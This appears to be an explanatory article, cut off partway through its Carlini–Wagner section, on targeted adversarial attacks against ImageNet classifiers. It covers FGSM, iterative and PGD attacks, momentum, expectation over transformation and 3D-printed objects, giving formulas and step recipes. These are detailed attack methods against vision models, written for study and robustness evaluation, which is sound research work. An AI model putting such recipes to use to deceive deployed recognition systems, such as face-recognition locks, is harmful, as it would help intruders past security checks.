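# Targeted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Classifiers and the CleverHans Library

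## What is a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier?

A targeted adversarial attack is a small change to an image that makes a classifier give it a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives a typical example, using a photograph of a tabby cat that Google's Inception v3 classifier first labels correctly. Athalye arbitrarily picks "guacamole" as the wrong label and runs a hundred rounds of a short program that adjusts the pixels, keeping each colour value within 2 steps of its original on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The classifier then gives guacamole a probability of about 99%, although the changed image is "visually indistinguishable from the original".

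An untargeted attack only has to make the classifier output any wrong label, which may be useless to an attacker with a specific goal. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the example of an intruder at a building with face recognition on the door. The door opens only if the system mistakes the intruder for someone with access, so being mistaken for a random stranger doesn't help.

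When two laboratories each write their own code for such an attack, they cannot easily tell whether a difference in their results comes from the classifiers or from the code. CleverHans is an open-source Python library that collects implementations of published attacks so that everyone can run the same ones. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compares new attacks with four older methods. Carlini and Wagner rewrote three of the four and took the last from CleverHans, which they first made 50 times faster.

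### From pixels to a label

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers usually use the name to mean the task of giving each photograph one of 1,000 labels. Some labels are very different, like "washer" and "guacamole", while others are similar, especially the many breeds of dog. Goodfellow uses one of the labels, the dhole, an Asian wild dog, to show that people are not especially good at this task either. Much of the early work on attacks uses Inception v3, a classifier from 2015 that better ones have long since overtaken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, report its accuracy as 78.0%, or 93.9% if the correct label only has to be among its five best guesses.

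Inception v3 takes in a square image of 299 by 299 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. That makes 268,203 numbers. The network passes them through a long series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by fixed weights and applies a simple non-linear function. Out of the last layer come 1,000 raw scores, one for each class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

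p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The p_i then lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a simplified classifier has only three classes, with logits of 6 for tabby cat, 4 for tiger cat and 0 for guacamole. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The attacker therefore has to make guacamole's logit higher than tabby cat's.

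The version of Inception v3 that Athalye downloads produces 1,001 logits because it has an extra "background" class in first place. Athalye's code discards that logit, so guacamole is class 924. If the logit were kept, an attack aimed at class 924 would target the class just before guacamole.

### The loss and its gradient

To steer the pixels, the attacker needs a single number that measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a label t is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to t:

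L(x, t) = −log p_t(x)

The loss is 0 when the network gives t a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Athalye's program prints the loss every ten steps. For the cat image, the loss for guacamole is 4.19 at step 10, a probability of about 1.5%. At step 20 it is 0.58, or 56%, and the attack has already succeeded, since no other class can have a probability above 44%. The last eighty steps only raise the probability of guacamole further, and the loss ends at 0.009.

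Training a network uses the same loss, but the programmer computes it for the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Both use the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number changed slightly while the others stayed the same. For the attacker, that list has 268,203 entries, one for each colour value in the image. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, computes them all in one backward pass through the layers, so attacks on such large inputs take little compute.

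The mathematics of the last step is short enough to write out. Putting softmax into the loss gives L = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j), and the slope of L with respect to each logit is then

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1 if i is the target, and p_i otherwise.

In the three-class example, with guacamole as the target, the slopes of the loss are 0.88 for the tabby cat logit, 0.12 for tiger cat and −0.998 for guacamole. Reducing the loss therefore means raising the guacamole logit and lowering the other two, each in proportion to its current probability, so tabby cat is lowered the most. Applying the chain rule back through the layers then gives the slope for each pixel.

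### How large is the change?

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, δ = x′ − x. Two measures of its size matter most. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value:

‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|

The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points in a space with 268,203 dimensions:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²)

An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel, but none of them by much. An L2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The same change can have very different sizes under the two measures. If every colour value moves by 2/255, the L∞ size is about 0.008, while the L2 size is about 4.1.

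Researchers write the limit, ε, in several ways, depending on the scale they use for pixels. The most common limit looks like this:

| Range of the colour values | The same limit ε |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, often shortened to 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 16/255 ≈ 0.0627 |

The last row is a common source of mistakes. Inception v3 works internally with values from −1 to 1, so a limit copied from a paper that uses 0 to 1 allows only half the intended change. Athalye avoids this by setting the limit on the 0-to-1 image, before the conversion. Rounding the limit usually matters less, but it can rule out a whole step. Athalye and colleagues equate 0.031 with 8/256, which is slightly less than 8/255. For an image stored in whole steps from 0 to 255, a strict limit of 0.031 allows a change of 7 steps but not 8.

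L2 figures need even more care, because some authors divide by the number of pixels and others do not. Athalye and colleagues divide, and one of the defences they test has an L2 limit of 0.005. That limit cannot be compared directly with the L2 sizes of around 1 that Carlini and Wagner report for changes that nobody can see, because Carlini and Wagner do not divide.

Neither norm measures what a person notices, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. As a rule of thumb, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, kept ε to 16 or less on the 0-to-255 scale in most of their experiments, because changes of that size look like faint noise, if they show at all. Goodfellow gives a different reason for limiting ε. Nobody has labelled the altered images, so an evaluator who wants to score the classifier on them automatically has to assume that the original label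 still applies, and the limit is meant to make that assumption safe. On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without turning the picture into something else, whether or not people can see the change. Goodfellow adds that the set-up is a game for basic research, since real attackers are seldom confined to tiny changes.

### The two problems side by side

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) treats targeted and untargeted attacks as the same problem of finding the valid image closest to the original, under a chosen norm, that the classifier gives an accepted label. A targeted attack accepts only the target label, while an untargeted attack accepts any label except the correct one. In practice, attackers look for either the smallest change that works or the best result within a fixed limit on the change.

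| | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds if | C(x′) = t, where t ≠ y | C(x′) ≠ y |
| Labels that count as success | 1 of 1,000 | 999 of 1,000 |
| Smallest change | minimise D(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = t | minimise D(x, x′) subject to C(x′) ≠ y |
| Fixed limit | minimise L(x′, t) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε | maximise L(x′, y) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε |

In every version x′ must also be a real image, with all its values between 0 and 1.

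The bottom row shows how the two differ in code. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target label, while an untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label without specifying which wrong label should replace it. On ImageNet, the replacement is often a similar class. Kurakin and colleagues mention one breed of sled dog being misclassified as another, and Athalye and colleagues mention a German shepherd being misclassified as a Doberman. This is one reason evaluators tend to prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet.

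An image that the classifier gives the attacker's target label also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but the reverse is seldom true. Either kind of attack can fail. Researchers usually still call the result an adversarial image when the classifier labels it correctly, which lets them speak of a success rate. The targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gives the target label. If the attacker wanted a cat to be labeled guacamole and the classifier labels it a bathtub, the attack counts as a failure.

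### Choosing the target

Guacamole was an arbitrary choice of target, but an experiment on a thousand images needs a rule for choosing targets. The simplest is to pick each target at random from all the wrong labels, as Athalye and colleagues do in their tests of ImageNet defences.

Kurakin and colleagues prefer the least likely label as the target, meaning the one the network gives the lowest probability on the unaltered image. For a good classifier, this label is usually very different from the true class, so the attack might make the network classify a dog as an airplane. The label is also easy to find, because it only requires running the network once.

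The most thorough rule is to target every wrong label in turn and report the easiest and the hardest. Trying all 999 wrong labels takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and Wagner try a random sample of 100 per image. Their hardest case is therefore somewhat easier than the hardest of all 999. The easiest case amounts to an untargeted attack, which succeeds without changing the image if the classifier already has it wrong. Carlini and Wagner therefore attack only images that Inception v3 classifies correctly.

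The choice of target greatly affects how much the image must change. With Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the average change needed on ImageNet was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 in the column labelled "Least Likely". (Their text describes a search for the hardest label, which may not be the least likely one.) The attack succeeded every time, so the sevenfold spread comes entirely from the rule for picking the target. Even the largest of these changes is tiny. Moving a single colour value from one end of its range to the other is a change of L2 size 1, and the attack spreads its change over the whole picture.

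Carlini and Wagner write that their L∞ attack can make the classifier output any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1 step in 255. The averages they report are slightly higher, at about 1.5 steps for random targets and 2.5 for the hardest targets, so some images must have needed more than one step, though a viewer would not see the difference.

### What the attacker can see

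Athalye's program needs white-box access because it uses the network's weights to compute the gradient. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, the standard reference for such terms, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data (NIST, 2025). The guacamole attack requires less, since the architecture and weights are enough to compute a gradient. Few outsiders have even those for a commercial system, but researchers assume the attacker does in order to test against the worst case.

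A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can typically only send it images and observe the outputs. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the model returns its probabilities or logits, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only the label. The attacker can also use transfer, which means building the image on a different model that they have full access to and hoping it works on the target too. Gray-box attacks fall between black-box attacks and those with full access to the target. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" for widely differing amounts of access, an ambiguity they can avoid by stating what the attacker could see. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, AI that takes actions by itself, and the 2025 edition stands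 until the draft is final.

Besides access to the model, the attacker needs a way to feed it the pixels unaltered. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* describes a cat photograph that an attack had altered so that Inception v3 classified it as a "desktop computer". Enlarging the image by a factor of 1.002 was enough to make "tabby cat" the top label again. Kurakin and colleagues had more success when they printed their attack images, photographed the prints with a phone and fed the photographs to the network, which still misclassified a large fraction of them. But they counted an attack as destroyed only if the correct label came back. An image that lost its target label and was assigned to some third class still counted as a success, so the measure does not show how often a chosen label would survive being photographed.

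## How do gradient steps move an image to a chosen label within a fixed limit?

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label, then moves every colour value by the full limit ε in the direction that lowers that loss. Longer attacks take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient before each one.

### The fast gradient sign method

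Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at the original image. If the perturbation δ is small enough, the loss changes roughly in proportion to it:

L(x + δ, t) ≈ L(x, t) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The attacker needs the sum on the right to be as negative as possible, with no δ_i larger than ε in either direction. The limit applies to each colour value separately, so the attacker can also choose each δ_i separately. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is −ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is +ε. In one line:

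x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

To a linear approximation, the loss falls by ε Σ_i |g_i|. The attacker then clips the colour values to the range from 0 to 1.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this attack in its untargeted form, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The targeted formula appears in a later paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). It replaces the correct label y in the loss with the target label t and changes the plus sign to a minus. Replacing the label without changing the sign would move the image away from the target.

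The sign function ignores the size of each slope, so a colour value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot. Under an L∞ limit this does not make the step less effective, because leaving one value alone does not let another move further. Under an L2 limit it would be inefficient, and the best single step is −ε g/‖g‖₂, which moves each value in proportion to its slope. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the FGSM formula without the sign function, and anyone who coded it literally would get a perturbation whose size depends on the gradient as well as ε.

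Suppose a classifier has three classes with logits 5, 2 and 1, and the attacker targets class 2. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the slopes of the loss on the three logits are about 0.94, −0.95 and 0.02. Reducing the loss therefore mostly means closing the gap of 3 between the leading class and the target, and class 3 contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

*Illustration 2: the effect of all the pixels together.* Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Suppose that the gap between two logits has an average absolute slope of 0.01 per colour value. Moving a single value by 1/255 changes the gap by about 0.00004. Moving all of them by 1/255, each in its helpful direction, changes the gap by

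150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the straight-line estimate held, that would turn the deficit of 3 from Illustration 1 into a lead of 2.9, with no colour value changed by more than one step in 255. Random noise of the same size barely changes the gap. If every slope has size 0.01 and each value moves up or down at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the gap typically changes by about 0.015.

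Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear unit to explain why such attacks exist. If the unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, a perturbation limited to ε per input can shift its output by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays fixed. They demonstrated the attack on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. A perturbation of 0.007 per value, which on that network's scale matches the smallest bit of an ordinary image file, was enough to change its label for a photograph.

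FGSM was introduced with the claim that adversarial images exist because networks are too linear, but the evidence is against this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the line from an image to its FGSM version. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions and bend only at the borders between them. If the linear explanation were right, the image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the FGSM direction was significantly less linear than a random direction. FGSM can still work, because it only needs the slope at the original image to show roughly which direction lowers the loss. The slope is a much less reliable guide to how far the loss will fall, and a targeted attack depends more on that estimate.

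### Why one step rarely reaches a chosen label

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), using random target labels. FGSM reached the target on fewer than 3% of images in every setting they tried. Raising ε made targeted FGSM less successful, although it helped the untargeted version.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found even lower success rates, despite a very large limit of 48 on the 0-to-255 scale. They used a single gradient step to attack several combinations of six classifiers, with full access to all six, and hit the target label on 0.1% to 0.5% of images. Choosing a wrong label at random would match the target about 0.1% of the time.

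Overshooting is part of the trouble. An untargeted attacker only has to move the image out of the correct label's region, so a step that goes too far usually still succeeds. A targeted attacker has to land the image inside one label's region, and *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) describes how too large a step can carry it through that region and out the other side. That would account for the falling success rates that Su and colleagues saw.

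The other part is competition from the remaining 998 labels, which the slopes in Illustration 1 help explain. Class 3 starts with a probability of 0.02, so the gradient gives it a weight of only 0.02, and the step does little to stop its logit from rising as a side effect. Suppose the step shifts the gap between classes 1 and 2 by the full 5.9 but leaves the three logits at 1, 3.9 and 6. The target now scores higher than the original label, but the classifier picks class 3. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar to the target, far more classes could end up ahead of the target in this way.

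A second gradient, computed at the new image, would reflect class 3's lead. With logits of 1, 3.9 and 6, the slopes become about 0.01, −0.89 and 0.89, so the next step goes almost entirely toward closing the gap between class 3 and the target. Many small steps succeed where a large one fails because each step is short enough for the straight-line estimate to be roughly right, and each new gradient accounts for whichever rival label is now strongest.

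Dong and colleagues raised their targeted success rate on the same combinations of classifiers from under 1% to between 99.6% and 99.9% by taking 20 small steps instead of one large one. Su and colleagues needed only ten steps to reach a high targeted success rate on all 18 of their classifiers, and they came close to 100% even when the target was the least likely label.

### The basic iterative and least-likely-class methods

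Kurakin and colleagues introduced the repeated version in their paper on the physical world. The basic iterative method, which other authors call I-FGSM, is untargeted:

x₀ = x

x_{k+1} = Clip_{x,ε}{ x_k + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_k, y)) }

Here α is the size of one step. After every step, clipping returns each colour value to within ε of its original value and keeps it in the valid range. On the 0-to-255 scale with ε = 8, a value that started at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, while one that started at 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255. Clipping always uses the original image as the reference, because if it used the previous step, the total change could grow with the number of steps.

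Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough for any colour value to reach the edge of its permitted range, with a few steps to spare. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

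The iterative least-likely-class method is the targeted counterpart. It keeps the least likely label for the unaltered image, y_LL, as its target throughout:

x_{k+1} = Clip_{x,ε}{ x_k − α · sign(∇ₓL(x_k, y_LL)) }

The clipping, the step size and the number of steps stay the same. Any other wrong label can replace y_LL, which makes this formula the basic targeted attack within an L∞ limit.

The two 2016 papers tested these methods on Inception v3, using all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The physical-world paper covers limits (ε) from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. Even at the smallest limits, FGSM halved the network's accuracy. Raising ε to about 32 made little further difference. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero as ε approached 128, but by then the noise was also destroying the images for human viewers. The iterative methods made much finer changes and fooled the network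 more often.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives exact figures for the smaller limits. They show the share of images that an ordinarily trained Inception v3 still labelled correctly:

| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative (untargeted) | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
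| Iterative, least likely label | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

These are historical results for a 2015 classifier with no defence. They count every image that loses its correct label, whatever label it gets instead, so they do not measure targeted success. In the one-step row, about 70% of the attacked images have a wrong label, but given Su and Dong's findings about single steps, very few of them can have the label the attacker aimed for. The paper's statement that the method in the bottom row causes misclassification in more than 99% of cases fits the figure for ε = 16, but it does not give the number of those images that got the least likely label.

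The result in the middle row is odd because an untargeted attack has the easier task, yet it leaves accuracy at around 26% while the targeted attack reduces it almost to zero. Dong and colleagues later ran the same untargeted method on Inception v3 with ten steps and ε = 16, and it fooled the network on all 1,000 images. The 26% figure therefore probably comes from something in the 2016 set-up, and it isn't good evidence that aiming at an unlikely label is generally the better way to cause errors.

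### Projected gradient descent and random starts

Both iterative methods begin at the original image, so running them twice gives the same result twice. If the path from there leads to a dead end, the attack fails even though a suitable image may exist elsewhere within the limit. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, usually starts from a random point in the permitted region. In its targeted form:

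x₀ = x + u, with each u_i drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k − α · sign(∇ₓL(x_k, t)) )

Π stands for projection, which replaces the image with the nearest permitted one. For an L∞ limit, the permitted region is a box and clipping gives the nearest point, so Π is the same as Clip above. For an L2 limit, the region is a ball. If the perturbation δ is longer than ε, Π multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. The image must also stay within the valid range of colour values.

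An attack that starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T does not need projection, because no colour value can move further than ε from its original value. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD loses this guarantee, because it starts away from the original image and can use any step size. With steps of ε/T, however, a colour value reaches the edge of its range only if every step moves it in the same direction. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) therefore treats ε/T as the minimum step size and projects after each step.

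Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. To see whether the starting point matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 random points for each of several images and recorded the final loss. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD.

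Mądry and colleagues based that influential conjecture on untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images with ten classes each, so their evidence does not directly cover targeted attacks on ImageNet. Similar final losses also matter less when the attacker needs one particular label, since one run can reach it while another with nearly the same loss does not. Restarts are an easy precaution. The attacker runs PGD several times from different starting points and succeeds on an image if any run reaches the target label.

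Researchers use these names inconsistently. Mądry and colleagues describe the repeated FGSM step as essentially PGD, and Su and colleagues treat I-FGSM as a form of PGD. A report that an image "resisted PGD" therefore means little unless it also gives the limit, step size, number of steps and number of restarts.

### How many steps, and which loss?

An attack may fail only because the attacker stopped too early. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) propose a check for this in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. After each step, the attacker records the lowest loss reached so far. If the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total fall in this loss, the attack was still making progress and needs more steps or larger ones. The check is meant for images on which the attack has not yet succeeded. Athalye's guacamole attack, for example, would fail the check at step 20 even though it had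 already reached its target.

Pintor and colleagues also found that some attacks returned the wrong image. The loss can rise between steps, especially if the steps are large, so an image may gain the target label at one step and lose it at a later one. An attack should therefore return the best image it has found, but the versions of PGD in CleverHans and three other popular libraries returned the last one.

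The choice of loss also affects the result. Cross-entropy weights each rival label by its current probability. A common alternative is the logit loss:

L(x, t) = max_{i ≠ t} z_i − z_t

The logit loss is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit, so the attack has succeeded once the loss is below zero. Its gradient depends only on those two logits. In Illustration 1 the two losses give almost the same direction because the leading class has nearly all the probability. They differ when several other labels have similar logits, because a step on the logit loss may lower the highest one and leave another highest at the next step.

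*Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) introduced a loss for targeted attacks that uses the logits of all classes. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, found more adversarial images with this loss than with the usual ones. The paper's full method also builds the limit ε into the loss. On ImageNet, its success rate was 8.2% to 14.9% higher than the next best attack's in relative terms, so if that attack succeeded 50% of the time, the full method would succeed roughly 54% to 57% of the time. The gain on CIFAR-10 was only 1.5% to 4.2%. The larger gain on ImageNet would make sense if competition between labels matters more when there are more of them, although the two datasets differ in other ways too.

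### Adding momentum

In the methods so far, each step depends only on the latest gradient. Dong and colleagues added a running total of past gradients, a standard technique in training neural networks known as momentum. Their targeted update is:

g_{k+1} = μ · g_k + ∇ₓL(x_k, t) / ‖∇ₓL(x_k, t)‖₁

x_{k+1} = x_k − α · sign(g_{k+1})

The total g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over from one step to the next. Setting μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative attack. Dong and colleagues settled on μ = 1, which counts every past gradient equally. Their printed formula for the targeted case has the loss in the numerator where its gradient should be, evidently a misprint. They start from the original image and take T steps of size ε/T, so the method needs no projection to stay within ε.

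Suppose one colour value has slopes of −3, −2 and +1 over three steps, after the division. The plain iterative attack raises the value twice and then lowers it. With μ = 1, the running totals are −3, −5 and −4, so the momentum attack raises it all three times, despite the brief reversal in slope. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps on Inception v3 were more similar with momentum than without.

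Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, matters here but would not for plain FGSM steps. As the target's probability approaches 1, all the slopes on the logits shrink towards zero, so without the division, large gradients from the start of the attack would dominate the total long after the image had moved.

Momentum adds almost nothing when the attacker has full access to the model. In the 20-step targeted test described above, it succeeded on 99.5% to 99.8% of images, against 99.6% to 99.9% for the plain method. Momentum helps against models whose internals the attacker cannot see, and the method won both attack contests in a 2017 competition for that reason. Targeted attacks on such models were still hard. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports one team's tests, in which images built on a single model almost never got the target label from a different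 one.

### Printed attacks

All of these attacks assume that the network receives exactly the pixels the attacker computed. Kurakin and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by printing original and attacked images side by side and photographing the pages with a phone. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page, and did not adapt the attacks to the camera. A program then used codes in the corners of each page to find, straighten and crop the pictures.

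For each method and limit they used 102 randomly chosen images. They also ran a "prefiltered" test, with only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, after it. The destruction rate is the share of successful attacks that photographing undid by bringing back the correct label. At ε = 16 the results were:

| Attack | Correct, original photographed | Correct, attacked file | Correct, attack photographed | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, prefiltered images |
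|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The targeted method, which was almost perfect on files, became nearly useless, lowering accuracy by only 11 points compared with photographs of the originals. FGSM, the crudest of the three, lost hardly any of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle patterns of pixels that fit together exactly, and that printing and photographing break up these patterns. The last two columns support this. For both iterative methods, the prefiltered attacks were more fragile, even though the network was so confident in its mistakes on them.

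In tests with simulated distortions, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues expected that an attacker who took the camera into account while building the image would do better.

### Expectation over transformation

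Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, worked out how to do this. An ordinary attack finds an image that gets the target label when the network sees it exactly as computed. Theirs looks for one that gets the label on average over many views, such as rotated, enlarged, darker or noisier versions. They called the method expectation over transformation, or EOT. If v is a view drawn at random from a range that the attacker has chosen, the attack maximises

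E_v[ log p_t(v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

The first term is the log-probability of the target label, averaged over views. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, on the visible difference d between the altered and original pictures as the network would receive them. This penalty replaces the fixed limit ε, so EOT in this form does not guarantee that each colour value stays within a set distance of the original. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

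Nobody can compute the average over all possible views, so the attacker estimates it at every step:

1. Draw n random views v₁, …, v_n.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute the target's log-probability.
3. Backpropagate through the network and through the view itself, to get a gradient for the pixels of the original image.
4. Average the n gradients, take a step, and draw new views.

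Averaging the gradients across angles mostly cancels out changes that help from one angle but hurt from the others, leaving changes that help from most angles. The same averaging works in PGD with a strict ε, using the mean gradient instead of a single one.

For 2D images, Athalye and colleagues allowed for rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on Inception v3, with a random target for each, and tested each result on 1,000 new random views. On average, 96.4% of the views got the target label and 0.9% got the correct one. This method removes the weakness seen in OpenAI's cat image, which lost its "desktop computer" label when enlarged by 0.2%.

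Solid objects are harder, because turning an object hides some of its surface and distorts the rest. The attacker alters the object's texture, the coloured pattern on its surface. For a fixed camera position and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The rendering can therefore be written as Mx + b, where M is a matrix and x is the texture, and its gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at each step. Computing M and b for a new view took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 32 of the 40 views from one step to the next. On ten simulated objects with 20 random targets each, the classifier gave the target label to an average of 83.4% of views, though results varied a lot across objects and targets.

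Finally, they made two of the objects with a colour 3D printer: a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso". They widened the range of views to include camera noise, stronger changes in lighting and errors in the printed colours. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in ten. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

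The figures measure how often the classifier gave a randomly drawn target label, which the 2016 photographs did not test, and they show that an attack can produce a chosen label in the physical world. But they come from only two objects and one classifier, and the photographers chose their own angles. Many of the misses were close to the target. When the network did not label the turtle a rifle, it often labelled it a revolver or a holster.

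Robustness to more views also requires a larger change. Athalye and colleagues report that some of their altered pictures and textures were visibly different from the originals, although still easy to recognise. If the attack must work across too wide a range of views, or the allowed change is too small, there may be no solution.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) returned to flat prints and strict limits of 2 to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. It computes the loss from the network's predictions on real photographs of the prints instead of simulated views. Backpropagation cannot pass through a printer, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient as if the printer and camera had left the image unchanged. With this estimator, both FGSM and PGD reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases, but the test used only six images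 and measured how often the network missed the correct label, not how often it chose a target label. The same images worked poorly when given to the network directly as files. Printing was the main obstacle, as it had been for the turtle, whose printed colours differed noticeably from the computed ones.

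## How is the smallest change that reaches a chosen label found?

The attacks described so far work within a limit ε that the evaluator fixes beforehand, and on each image they either reach the target label or fail. In the smallest-change problem, the attacker may change the image as much as necessary, and the result is the distance from the original image to the closest one found that the classifier gives the target label. From these distances, an evaluator can compute the success rate at any limit in the same norm. The distances are only upper estimates, because a better attack may find a closer image.

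Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem in this form when they gave adversarial examples their name. Their version is targeted:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

A gradient method cannot use the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because the label stays the same as the image moves and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the target label:

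minimise c‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

They solved this for a series of values of c, using a version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable within bounds. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. They write that they looked for the smallest c that still gave the target label, but they probably meant the largest, because c multiplies the distance here and a larger c therefore favours a smaller change. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not, so the answer is approximate.

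The method found a close adversarial image for every sample tested, on every network. On AlexNet, it produced the label "ostrich" for randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. If this was calculated with the same formula as in the tests on handwritten digits, it is a root-mean-square change of about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

The method was slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) reported that it took more than 50 seconds on a laptop for a single tiny CIFAR-10 image, and they gave no timing for ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it took too much computation to run inside a training loop.

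### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of adding a loss to a distance and changed almost everything else. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )

The inner part of f is the logit loss described earlier, the highest rival logit minus the target's. The outer maximum keeps f from falling below −κ. The confidence margin κ ≥ 0 is the amount by which the target's logit should exceed the highest rival logit.

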